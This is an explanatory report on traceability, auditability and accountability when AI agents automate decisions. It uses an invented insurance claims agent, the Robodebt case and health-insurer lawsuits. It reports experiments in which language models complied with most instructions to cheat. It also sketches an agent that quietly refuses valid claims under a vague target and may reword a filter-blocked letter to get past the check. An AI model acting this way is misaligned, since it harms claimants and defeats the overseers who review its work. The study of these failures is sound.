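# Automating Work with AI: Ethical Oversight, Traceability and Auditable Decisions

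## What do traceability, auditability and accountability mean when AI does the work?

Traceability, auditability and accountability concern whether anyone can find out how an organisation made a decision, and whether someone has to answer for it. An insurer that turned down a claim thirty years ago would normally have had a paper file, a signature, and a claims handler who might remember the case. When an AI system does the handler's work, nobody remembers the case, and the file and signature exist only if someone has designed the process to include them.

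An invented example helps distinguish the terms. A home insurer receives 2,000 claims for water damage a day. Its engineers have built an AI agent to handle them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and uses tools to act on other systems. This one runs on another company's large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. One morning a customer claims €4,200 for a ruined kitchen floor. The agent reads the form and the photographs, fetches the policy, concludes that the water came from a slow leak, and refuses the claim under an exclusion for gradual damage. It then sends the refusal letter without any employee having looked at the claim.

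The customer, who believes that a pipe burst overnight, will ask what in the photographs indicated a slow leak, whether a person looked at them, and where to send the plumber's report that contradicts this finding. The insurer's internal auditor will ask whether the exclusion was part of this customer's policy on the day of the damage, and how many other customers received the same letter. The auditor will also need to know which version of the agent was running that morning, under which instructions, and who had approved it to refuse claims without a handler. A regulator would want to know who at the insurer is accountable for refusals, whether anyone could have changed the records since, and whether customers have a working means of contestation, a way for an affected person to challenge a decision and have someone review and correct it. Nobody could answer more than one or two of these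 questions from the refusal letter.

### Automation and augmentation

How hard these questions are depends partly on how much of the work the AI does. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, start from the usual distinction between automation, in which machines take over a human task, and augmentation, in which people work closely with machines to perform it. For tracing a decision, the most important difference is who makes it. Under automation, an AI system does a task or makes a decision that a person used to, and people at most check the results or handle exceptions. Under augmentation, a person does the task and makes the decision, and the AI supplies information, drafts or recommendations.

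These are the ends of a range. The insurer's agent is near the automation end. It would be near the other end if it only sorted the photographs and highlighted the relevant clause for a handler, and somewhere in between if it paid small claims on its own but passed every proposed refusal to a person.

The range applies to tasks, not whole jobs. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives the example of radiologists. AI may read mammograms better than a person, but the job has twenty-six other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient or agreeing a care plan with other doctors. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That count dates from 2018 and is weak evidence of what present systems can do, but the argument for looking at tasks one by one does not depend on the count being zero. A claims handler also interviews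 customers, negotiates with builders and notices when a story does not add up. "The insurer has automated claims handling" is therefore too vague to audit, because an auditor needs to know which tasks were automated and for which claims.

A task can also move along the range. Raisch and Krakowski describe how experienced personnel managers at the bank JP Morgan Chase worked with an AI system for a year to find reliable predictors of job performance and remove biased ones. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates, while managers kept the final selection. They expect such tasks to move back when conditions change, for instance when a bank starts to need data-science skills that did not appear in its old employee data. Because these roles can change, a description of who decides what needs to include a date.

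It also needs to match what people do. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, quotes 2018 European guidelines under which a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automated results without any actual influence on the outcome. The insurer's system is therefore still automation, not augmentation, if a handler clicks "confirm" on every refusal.

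*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, K and D, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which are often confused. Separating them can help identify who or what really made the decision. In the example, the prediction is that the leak was probably slow, the recommendation is to refuse the claim, the decision is the refusal, and the execution is sending the letter and closing the file. When a handler is involved, a person could intervene between any two of these steps. The insurer's agent completes all four in a few seconds, and the letter is the only record of them unless the engineers have made the agent record each step.

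### Accountability and the evidence for it

People use "accountability" as a general term of praise, which makes it hard to test for. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He instead defined it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He was writing about European government, but the definition also applies to companies with little adjustment. The actor can be a person or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

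Scholars have disputed whether the last element, consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it, arguing that the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because many ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still obtain redress. In the insurance case, suppose the insurer sends the customer three clear pages about slow leaks, but nobody who reads the customer's answer has the power to reverse the refusal. The insurer has then explained its decision without being held to account for it. Publishing a description of the claims agent on the company's website would not change this. Bovens treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, since no particular forum has to examine what a company discloses.

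Raisch and Krakowski write that organisations can extend accountability to machines, although responsibility stays with people because it requires intention. Under Bovens's definition, it seems doubtful that an agent can be the accountable actor. It can produce a justification on request, but it cannot face consequences such as a fine or a lost job. The insurer, or somebody who works there, therefore has to answer for the €4,200.

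A forum needs something to examine, and here the vocabulary becomes more technical. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, separate three levels:

- Accountability is the goal.
- Auditability is a property of the system: it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to reach a verdict.
- Auditing is the process of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

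A system therefore has to be auditable before anything goes wrong. The audit itself can wait for a complaint, but an auditor cannot create evidence that the system failed to keep. Nian and colleagues break auditability down into five conditions, the last of which concerns whether the evidence is trustworthy.

Their central claim is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". They use "accountable" more narrowly than Bovens does, to mean that an auditor can determine whether the system followed policy and who was responsible if it did not. In that sense the claim is close to true by definition. In Bovens's sense it needs a qualification, because a court could order the insurer to pay on the grounds that it cannot justify its refusal. The insurer would then face consequences without any usable records, but nobody would learn why the agent refused, or whether it had refused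 other customers for the same bad reason. The converse, that auditability guarantees accountability, is more clearly false, because an insurer with perfect records is still unaccountable if no one is entitled to question it.

Traceability is the ability to link an outcome to the data, system version, settings, rules and people that produced it. It is part of auditability but not enough for it on its own. One of the insurer's engineers might well trace the refusal to a particular version of the agent from private notes and memory, but an outside auditor would have no particular reason to believe the result.

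Three kinds of record support this work, but companies often have only the simplest, a log, and assume it is enough. A log is an automatic, time-ordered list of system events. For the refused claim, it might show that the agent opened the file at 09:14:07, fetched the policy two seconds later and sent a letter at 09:14:31. An audit trail is a protected record that links these events to approvals, owners and reasons. It shows who allowed this version of the agent to refuse claims, on what test results and within what limits. The decision record is the part of the audit trail that covers a single decision, in this case the refusal of the €4,200 claim.

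*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses a hypothetical bank to illustrate the difference between a log and an audit trail. The bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards a product that the underwriters later call unsuitable. To investigate, the bank must establish which version of the model was answering customers at the time, which instructions and settings were active, which users the new version had reached, who had approved it, and whether anyone had pushed through an emergency change. The paper notes that in many current deployments this information is scattered across engineers' experiment trackers, software release logs, configuration files and email threads. The bank may therefore be unable to put together a coherent timeline, even if each piece exists. The paper proposes recording approvals, waivers and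 the reasons for them as separate events, alongside the technical ones, in a tamper-evident store, where later changes to the record can be detected.

### The companies and people around the system

The invented insurer built its agent on another company's model, so the insurer holds the records of the claim and the other company holds the records of how it trained the model. A provider is a company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The European Union's AI Act defines both terms, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions. The insurer is a deployer because it uses the agent. It is also a provider because it built the agent and put it into service under its own name, and the Act's definition includes systems put into service for the provider's own use. The company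 that trained the model is the provider of that model. The Act also uses the term "downstream provider" for whoever builds a system around a model, including a model from another company.

A person at the insurer can oversee the agent in one of three ways. ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a summary of the EU's guidelines on trustworthy AI, lists them as human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. Asking what would happen to the letter if the person went home is a simple test, and more helpful than the names.

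A handler who approves each decision is in the loop, and no refusal goes out without the handler. At five minutes each, reviewing 2,000 claims a day takes about 167 hours, or the full-time work of about 21 people. The insurer presumably bought the technology to avoid that expense, so there will be pressure to shorten the reviews. Shorter reviews leave more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, even when it is wrong.

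A supervisor who monitors the agent and steps in is on the loop. The letter goes out unless the supervisor stops it. Over an eight-hour day, a claim passes about every fourteen seconds, so the supervisor relies on alarms and samples and may never see the €4,200 claim.

A manager who sets goals and reviews totals is further removed from individual decisions. *Principles into Practice*, a set of cards on military ethics, calls a similar position "over-the-loop" and describes it as strategic oversight without granular control, possibly with less information on which to base an intervention. The manager sees the kitchen floor case only as part of a total, but can see that refusals rose last month and can change the agent's instructions or switch it off.

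None of these positions is right for every task. In a checklist on human intervention, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) advises that oversight should fit the context and the level of risk, with more formal and robust arrangements where the risk to people is high. In every case, it asks organisations to define their oversight clearly and document it properly. For the auditor, the documentation matters as much as the choice, because "a human was involved" could describe the handler, the supervisor or the manager, and only the handler would have read the claim.

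### Why rules are easier to trace than models, and models than agents

Insurers used written rules to automate decisions long before language models existed. Raisch and Krakowski explain that experts spell out conditions ("if") and consequences ("then"), and the machine does only what the rules prescribe. For example, if a leak lasted more than 14 days, then the claim might be refused under the gradual-damage exclusion. To trace a refusal, an auditor needs the version of the rule, the number of days on file, and the name of whoever set the 14-day limit. Large rule systems can become tangled, and the customer may still dispute the number of days, but the reason for the refusal is already in writing before the machine makes the decision.

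A machine learning model learns from examples, without anyone programming the rule explicitly. The wording of the exclusion may well be in the agent's instructions, where anyone can read it, but the step from a brown stain in a photograph to "slow leak" depends on a very large set of numbers, adjusted in training on data that the insurer probably never saw. That step therefore can't be traced to a written rule or the person who wrote it. Raisch and Krakowski add that when experts and a model have refined each other's judgements over many rounds, separating their influence on the result becomes difficult or even impossible. Tracing can still establish that a particular version, with particular instructions, settings and inputs, produced the refusal, which lets the insurer find every other claim that version handled. It can't establish why the model produced that result, which is partly why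 Ojewale and colleagues focus more on recording the process around a model than on explaining its interior.

A model that classifies one photograph has an input and an output, but an agent also chooses the steps in between. The claims agent decides as it goes which documents to open, which databases to query and whether to retry after a failure, so two similar claims may take different routes. Nian and colleagues point out that an ordinary trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an investigator has to infer how the steps are connected. If the agent opened both the plumber's report and an old note about damp, the trace will list both but not show which of them led to the refusal.

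Agents also pass work to other agents, and an action's delegation chain is the sequence of people, agents, tools and services through which authority passed before the action. In one scenario from Nian and colleagues, one agent hands a task to a second, which calls an outside service through a third party's add-on. The log shows the second agent's call but omits the first agent and how the add-on was chosen. Similarly, the insurer's claims agent might ask a separate damage-assessment agent for an opinion, and that agent might buy a weather report. If the log holds only the weather query, an auditor can see which program acted last but not who set it to work or on whose authority.

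## How can automating work weaken ethical oversight?

Much of the ethical oversight in a claims department or a benefits office is informal. A handler thinks a file looks odd and rings the customer, or a team leader tells her manager that a new rule is producing letters she would not want to sign. Job descriptions rarely mention this work, so an organisation that automates the task can lose it without anyone deciding to. Five mechanisms can cause this loss, and the evidence for them is uneven. A public inquiry documented the first in great detail, while the fourth rests largely on philosophical argument.

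### Fewer chances to notice, question or refuse

The best-documented case is Robodebt, the popular name for a programme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, reported on it in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview, which describes the work that the department's officers stopped doing.

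The department had compared welfare records with tax records since 1991, according to *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, a 2017 paper by Meers, Durvasula and colleagues at the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the office that investigates complaints about federal agencies. Officers used to treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They investigated about 20,000 a year, choosing those where an overpayment looked most likely. An officer read the file, asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer could spread a year's income evenly over the debt period only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures.

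Robodebt reversed this order. The tax office's figure became the main evidence, and the recipient had to go online and disprove it, sometimes for a job that had ended five years earlier. If the recipient did not resolve the mismatch, software divided the income equally among the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which that average exceeded what a recipient could earn before losing benefit. Some people logged in and confirmed a correct annual total, unaware that the software would average it.

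Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so averaging could produce false debts. For example, someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lose the job, and live on benefits for the other 13. Their annual income of A$13,000 averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so the software would record A$500 of income even for the fortnights when they earned nothing. If A$500 was over the limit for a full benefit, the software would treat part of a correctly paid benefit as a debt.

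An officer working on this case under the old process would have had several chances to stop it. The payslips, the employer's payroll records or a conversation with the person would have shown the gap. Robodebt also added a 10 per cent penalty automatically, whereas previously an officer had to judge whether the recipient was at fault, for example by knowingly failing to declare income.

The department also made its remaining officers harder to reach. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online, and it told officers to send people back to the website. Pilots in 2015 had already shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts based on averaged earnings against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those in the online system.

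After a legal challenge and a class action, the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and write off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reported that the programme affected more than 440,000 people, and that a further A$475 million settlement, which the government announced in September 2025, would bring total redress to about A$2.4 billion. That settlement still needed court approval at the time, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*.

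None of this involved machine learning. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the Commission's description of a set of business rules that was "extremely rigid". According to the same article, the government had hoped to use AI, but its data science agency warned that the data might not be good enough. An auditor could have quickly traced the debts to the averaging rule. The rule still stayed in use for about four years, which shows that traceability achieves little when the people who can change a rule want to keep it.

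People did object to Robodebt, which suggests that involving more of them would not have been enough. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly set aside debts because averaging did not prove them. The Department of Human Services corrected those cases but kept using averaging. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice against averaging, but neither department had the advice finalised or acted on it.

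The Commission concluded that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, but it also blamed the suppression of concerns. Before automation, a compliance officer who rang an employer and found no debt could close the file without asking anyone. Automation removed that check and left objections that management could ignore. A lawyer who thought the whole programme unlawful, for example, had to persuade senior officials who were counting on the savings.

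The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed this in two of its 57 recommendations. It asked the agency that now pays benefits to consult frontline staff while designing new programmes, and to have managers review and respond to staff feedback afterwards. The invented insurer would need something similar. A handler who dealt with thirty water claims a day might well have noticed within a week that the gradual-damage exclusion was being applied to burst pipes, but the agent that replaced her will not flag this unless its engineers have built in a check for it.

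### One error repeats before anyone complains

Human errors vary from one person to the next. If one claims handler refuses a doubtful claim and another pays a similar one, they may discover the disagreement when they talk. Software makes the same mistake in every case that meets the same conditions, without a second handler whose different decision might expose it.

Delay makes this worse. Suppose the insurer's agent wrongly refuses 3 per cent of its 2,000 daily claims, or 60 a day, because it misclassifies a certain kind of stain as a slow leak. If it takes six weeks for the first complaint to arrive and for someone to investigate it, the agent will have sent 2,520 wrong letters by then. If one customer in twenty complains, the insurer will receive 126 complaints about those letters in total, which a large company could easily mistake for its usual volume.

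Under Robodebt, the department went from investigating around 20,000 mismatches a year by hand to sending about 20,000 letters a week from September 2016. At that rate, it would send 240,000 letters in twelve weeks. By December, newspapers and social media were full of accounts from people whose debts were demonstrably wrong.

Two American health insurers face lawsuits over similar concerns, and both cases require separating what journalists reported, what the plaintiffs allege and what a court has found.

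The insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to compare the procedure on a claim with a list of diagnoses for which it would cover that procedure. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for the news organisation ProPublica, drew on internal company documents. It reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that pace, 300,000 refusals would take about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim.

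Cigna disputes this account, describing PxDx as a simple sorting tool that does not use AI and that speeds up payment for common, relatively cheap procedures. It has also pointed out that the review happens after treatment, so a refusal does not prevent anyone from getting care. A refusal can still leave the patient with the bill. Customers sued in California in 2023, arguing that their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The judge was deciding whether the complaint described a possible legal wrong, not whether Cigna had committed one.

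The second system, nH Predict, came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns. It estimates how long an older patient will need care in a rehabilitation facility after leaving hospital. In 2023 Ross and Herman reported in the health publication STAT that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the predicted length. That November the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that it used the predictions to cut off payment against the advice of patients' doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow the criteria of Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

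The complaint alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the first figure does not support the "90 per cent error rate" that newspapers often reported. The low appeal rate is more relevant to oversight. If both figures are right, patients would appeal about 200 of every 100,000 refusals and win 180, and nobody would review the other 99,800. The error rate among those could be high or low, and nobody could tell which from appeals alone.

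In February 2025 the Minnesota court dismissed most of the families' claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws they relied on. It let two claims proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the plan documents told members that clinical staff and physicians would make these decisions. The case then moved to discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. As with Cigna, the ruling did not decide whether the algorithm was inaccurate or whether it had replaced the staff's judgement.

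One advantage of uniform errors is that an organisation can correct them together once it has found them. The Australian government could cancel every debt that used averaging because the cases shared a method. Finding 381,000 separate misjudgements by individual officers would have been much harder. But this only helps if someone is looking for the error, and an organisation that relies on complaints to find it is relying on the people with the least time, money and information.

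### Delegation creates moral distance

The decision-makers discussed so far were too few or too hurried to object. Automation may also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in 13 experiments, published in *Nature* as *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025).

The first study used a standard test of honesty. Each of 597 participants observed ten die rolls in private and received one US cent for every point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they rolled. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three groups had a machine report for them and differed only in how they instructed it.

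| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six outcomes | about 75% |
| Chose one of three example datasets to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat by writing rules, a participant had to write something like "if the roll is 2, report 6", whereas someone using the dial only had to turn it towards profit. Köbis and colleagues explain the difference by saying that people dislike seeing themselves as liars, and a vague instruction lets them benefit from a lie without stating it. The researchers had not expected the drop from 95 to 75 per cent, which suggests that delegation has some effect even when a person has to spell out the lie. In a second study, with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half chose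 to delegate, whichever type of instruction was on offer, and the pattern among them was almost the same as in the first study.

In the third study, the researchers asked 390 participants to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI one, and recruited another 975 people to act as the human agents. Participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from the AI agents than from the human ones. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 79 per cent, while many of the human agents reported honestly even though it cost them money.

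A fourth study repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which participants earned money and then declared their income, knowing that a 35 per cent tax would go to the Red Cross. The machines complied with about 60 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully. Across both games, the human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40 per cent. Participants in the tax game asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines than from people. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9 per cent of income and human agents to declare 85.0 per cent.

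The researchers also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had less effect than an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the participant's own message. That is discouraging for a company with hundreds of automated tasks, which would need to predict the form of dishonesty in each one. But these models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since, so their compliance rates are poor evidence of how an agent would behave in late 2026. The first two studies hold up better because they measured what people asked for and did not use a language model.

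Other reasons for caution are that the stakes were a few cents and the participants had no colleagues, professional duties or auditor to worry about. Moral distance can also arise when people delegate to other people. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, a 2022 paper by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which people who delegated a decision about sharing money tended to choose the human agents who would give away the least. In the paper's own experiment, by contrast, delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in a game where a group had to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Delegation to AI therefore doesn't make people behave worse in every setting. The risk seems greatest where the person gains from misconduct and can ask for it in vague terms.

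Insurance can easily meet both conditions. A manager might instruct the claims agent to "reduce payouts for gradual damage by 8 per cent, within policy terms". The instruction does not mention refusing valid claims, and the manager may not intend that. If she gave the same target to a team of handlers, some would ask which claims she had in mind, and a few might refuse. The agent may start treating ambiguous stains as slow leaks without asking. An auditor who examined only the €4,200 refusal would find a questionable judgement about a photograph but miss the target that made it more likely.

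### Responsibility spreads until nobody seems to hold it

When an AI agent wrongly refuses a customer's request, those involved may each have a truthful defense. The manager can say she only set a target, the engineer who wrote the agent's instructions can say he followed the policy wording, and the company that trained the model can say it has never heard of the customer.

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Nissenbaum used the phrase "many hands", which political theorists had applied to government, to describe the difficulty of assigning blame when many people contribute to a harm. Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. Software errors contributed, but so did the removal of hardware safety devices from the design, inadequate testing and a slow response to early reports.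 No one person caused the harm alone. Nissenbaum argued that people tend to conclude in such cases that no one is to blame, which does not follow, because several people can each be at fault.

She named three other barriers to accountability. People treat software bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer itself, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. All three are still familiar. "The system refused your claim" is an example of blaming the computer, and a customer may well hear it from an employee who cannot see how the decision was made.

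Robodebt did not use AI, but it involved many people. Public servants designed it, ministers and the Cabinet approved it, and lawyers, consultants and the Ombudsman examined it at some stage. When Australia's anti-corruption commission later reinvestigated the conduct of six people referred to it by the Royal Commission, it heard 39 witnesses in private. They included 28 public servants, four employees of the consultancy PwC and an ombudsman, according to Independent Australia's opinion article *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all*. The Independent reported that, after the 2025 settlement, the head of the Australian Council of Social Service complained that the people who had designed and authorised the scheme had still not been held accountable.

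Matthias made a stronger claim in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that with some machines there may be no suitable candidate for blame, rather than too many, as in the problem of many hands. He reasoned that it is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. In his view, some machines learn from experience after they leave the factory, so they come to act on rules that nobody wrote and nobody can fully predict. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator meets the condition for some of their actions. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

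The insurer's agent only partly fits this description. It doesn't keep learning from claims unless someone retrains it, but nobody at the company could have predicted how it would interpret this particular stain. The argument is weakest at its first step, because the insurer could foresee that some refusals would be wrong, even if it couldn't foresee this one, and it chose to send them without review. People are routinely responsible for risks they knowingly run, even when they can't predict who will be harmed.

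Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reply that "the" responsibility gap is several problems with different causes. In the insurance case they would look roughly like this:

- A culpability gap exists if the customer has suffered a wrong but no individual did anything blameworthy.
- A moral accountability gap exists if the people who built or used the agent can't explain their own part in the refusal to those it affected.
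- A public accountability gap exists if a public body cannot explain an automated decision to citizens or to the institutions that scrutinise it. An insurer has a similar problem with its regulator.
- An active responsibility gap exists if engineers and managers did not know that preventing wrongful refusals was part of their job, or had no means of doing it.

Separating them is useful because they need different remedies. Better records would help with the second and third, and clear duties and training with the fourth. The first may remain even in a well-run company, where compensation could still be due although nobody deserves punishment. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject the view that the problem is an illusion, but warn against expecting a single technical or legal fix.

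Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with these machines. Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility while a technology is being developed, and that complexity alone does not produce one. Johnson's position is more convincing for a company automating a task. Before the agent sends its first letter, the insurer can name a person to answer for wrongful refusals and give that person the authority to stop the agent. Robodebt also supports Johnson's emphasis on human choices, since a simple averaging rule that learned nothing still left the public asking who was responsible. Matthias may be right that some harms will have no culpable author, but his argument does not excuse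 an organisation that never assigned responsibility.

### Reasons disappear with the staff, and logs serve the engineers

Staff in a claims department often record their reasoning without meaning to. A handler types "customer says pipe burst overnight, sounds credible, waiting for plumber" into the case notes, emails a colleague to ask how others are reading the new exclusion, and writes a handover note about three difficult files before going on leave. If the customer complains, an investigator can use these notes and emails to work out what the handler believed and why. When an AI agent does the work instead, nobody has a reason to write them, and the investigator loses that evidence.

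The Robodebt inquiry shows how much an investigation can depend on written records. According to the policy website APO's summary of the report, Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, direct evidence was so lacking that the Commission had to quote emails, briefs and other documents at length to support its conclusions. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents. The debt notices were no help because they did not explain how the department had calculated the debts.

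Reviewers can have a system's rules without knowing the reasons behind them, as an episode from 2017 shows. The Ombudsman examined the programme's business rules and concluded that the debts were accurate. Meers and colleagues repeated this finding but qualified it, saying the decisions were accurate "based on the information which is available", meaning the tax data. The software did calculate correctly in that narrow sense, but the evidence on whether the department was allowed to calculate debts this way was in the legal advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for that advice, officials supplied it with an explanation that the Royal Commission later found to be untrue. Ministers then cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the programme was lawful.

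Human decisions can be opaque too, and the old paperwork had gaps. The proposal that went to the Cabinet did not mention averaging, the critical legal advice of 2018 stayed in draft, and the Commission recommended standards for how public servants document important decisions. Still, the emails contained reasons, because people had written them to persuade or warn one another.

Automated systems produce far more records than a claims department ever did, but mostly of another kind. Engineers design logs to find out why software failed or ran slowly, so the insurer's log may hold hundreds of entries about response times and none about why the agent suspected a slow leak. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, found a similar imbalance in what people publish about AI agents. They examined 63 research papers, technical documents and other public sources, and noted which functions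 each one made clearly visible:

| Function | Sources (of 63) in which it was clearly visible |
|---|---|
| Control over which tools the agent uses | 40 |
| Monitoring traces | 37 |
| Points at which a person or policy can stop the agent | 6 |
| Checking by something independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery after a wrong action | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 |

The study covers only public material, chosen for its technical detail, so it can't show how common these controls are inside companies. An insurer might well have an appeals process that no engineering paper would mention. The table does suggest what people who build and write about agents have focused on. Shi and DiFranzo argue that being able to observe a system can become a substitute for accountability. A company that can replay every step its agent took may feel in control, while the customer has no reference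 number to quote and nobody to send the plumber's report to.

The evidence for this fifth mechanism is mostly indirect. Robodebt shows that informal records were valuable to an inquiry, and Shi and DiFranzo show what public descriptions of agents tend to leave out. Neither compared what an investigator could find in the same department before and after automation. That comparison would settle how much information disappears.

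### What comes from automation and what comes from how it was introduced

Robodebt comes close to a test of this because the department ran a manual version of the programme in 2015. Staff handled those cases, but they also relied on the tax data to raise a debt when someone did not reply. The central error was therefore a policy decision that did not need automation. Software then let the department apply that policy to 20,000 people a week, which it could never have done with its existing officers. Managers also chose to leave out the telephone number, shift the burden of proof and disregard the tribunal's decisions, and they could have chosen differently with the same software.

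Automation is inherently fast and uniform, so a system that decides thousands of cases by one method will repeat its errors just as quickly. A company can only choose how soon it finds them. Some loss of human attention is also unavoidable, but how much depends on the design. The insurer could send a handler every refusal above €1,000, a random fifty a day, or none. Keeping a person in the process does not ensure careful review either. If ProPublica's figures are right, Cigna had doctors approve every refusal but gave them about a second for each, which makes automation bias hard to avoid.

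Moral distance seems to come partly from delegation itself and partly from the system's design, and the experiments give a rough estimate of each effect. Honesty fell by about 20 percentage points when participants delegated by writing explicit rules, and by another 60 when they could use the profit dial instead. These figures can't be applied directly to an insurance company, but they suggest that how people give instructions may matter more than whether they delegate.

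The last two mechanisms result mostly from how an organisation introduces the technology. An insurer that uses a language model can still name who is responsible for wrongful refusals, and can record the target the manager set, who approved it, and any objections staff raised before they left.

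## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

To reconstruct a decision, an auditor needs to know what the system did at the time and what people had decided about the system beforehand. A company can log both in great detail and still omit an entry needed to settle a dispute. A safer approach is to start with the questions an auditor will ask, then choose the fields needed to answer them.

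### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues begin with the verdict an audit should produce. It covers what action was taken, in what context, whether it complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the supporting record resists alteration. Each part needs its own evidence, which gives five conditions. The figures in the last column are for the invented insurer.

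| Condition | Auditor's question | Main metric | The refused claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the record | 9 of 12 (0.75) |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that appear in the record | 3 of 5 (0.60) |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the system complied? | Share of policies that the record can decide | 4 of 6 (0.67) |
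| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of relevant actions with a complete chain back to whoever set them off | 6 of 12 (0.50) |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the evidence? | Level on a scale from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signed) | Level 0 |

Relevant actions are those that interact with the outside world or pass on authority, such as database queries, file operations, approvals and handovers to other agents. Suppose the claims agent took 12 such actions between opening the file and sending the letter, but the log contains only nine. The missing three are a search of old claims that turned up a note about damp, the handover of the photographs to a damage-assessment agent, and a first refusal letter that an automatic filter blocked. Coverage is 0.75, but the metric gives every action equal weight, and the customer's lawyer would probably ask about these three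 first.

A log entry can also lack the detail needed to reconstruct an action. If an entry shows that the agent downloaded photographs but not which ones, the action still counts towards coverage. A second metric, record fidelity, accounts for this missing detail. It is the share of necessary fields that survive for each recorded action, averaged across all recorded actions. If each of the nine entries kept three of five necessary fields, fidelity would be 0.6.

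Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases of a run, including failed attempts. The agent's run had five: intake, assessment, a first letter, a revision and dispatch. The filter blocked the first letter because it cited no evidence of how long the leak had lasted, and the agent reworded it and passed on the second try. The log shows only intake, assessment and dispatch, so the refusal letter seems to have passed the first time, and an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a wording that got past the check. A companion metric, gap burden, measures how much is missing, in steps or in time. If the two lost phases took nine seconds, the gap burden is nine seconds. Nian and colleagues leave open how to tell whether a phase is absent from the log because it never happened or because nothing recorded it. Markers at the start and end of each phase might resolve this.

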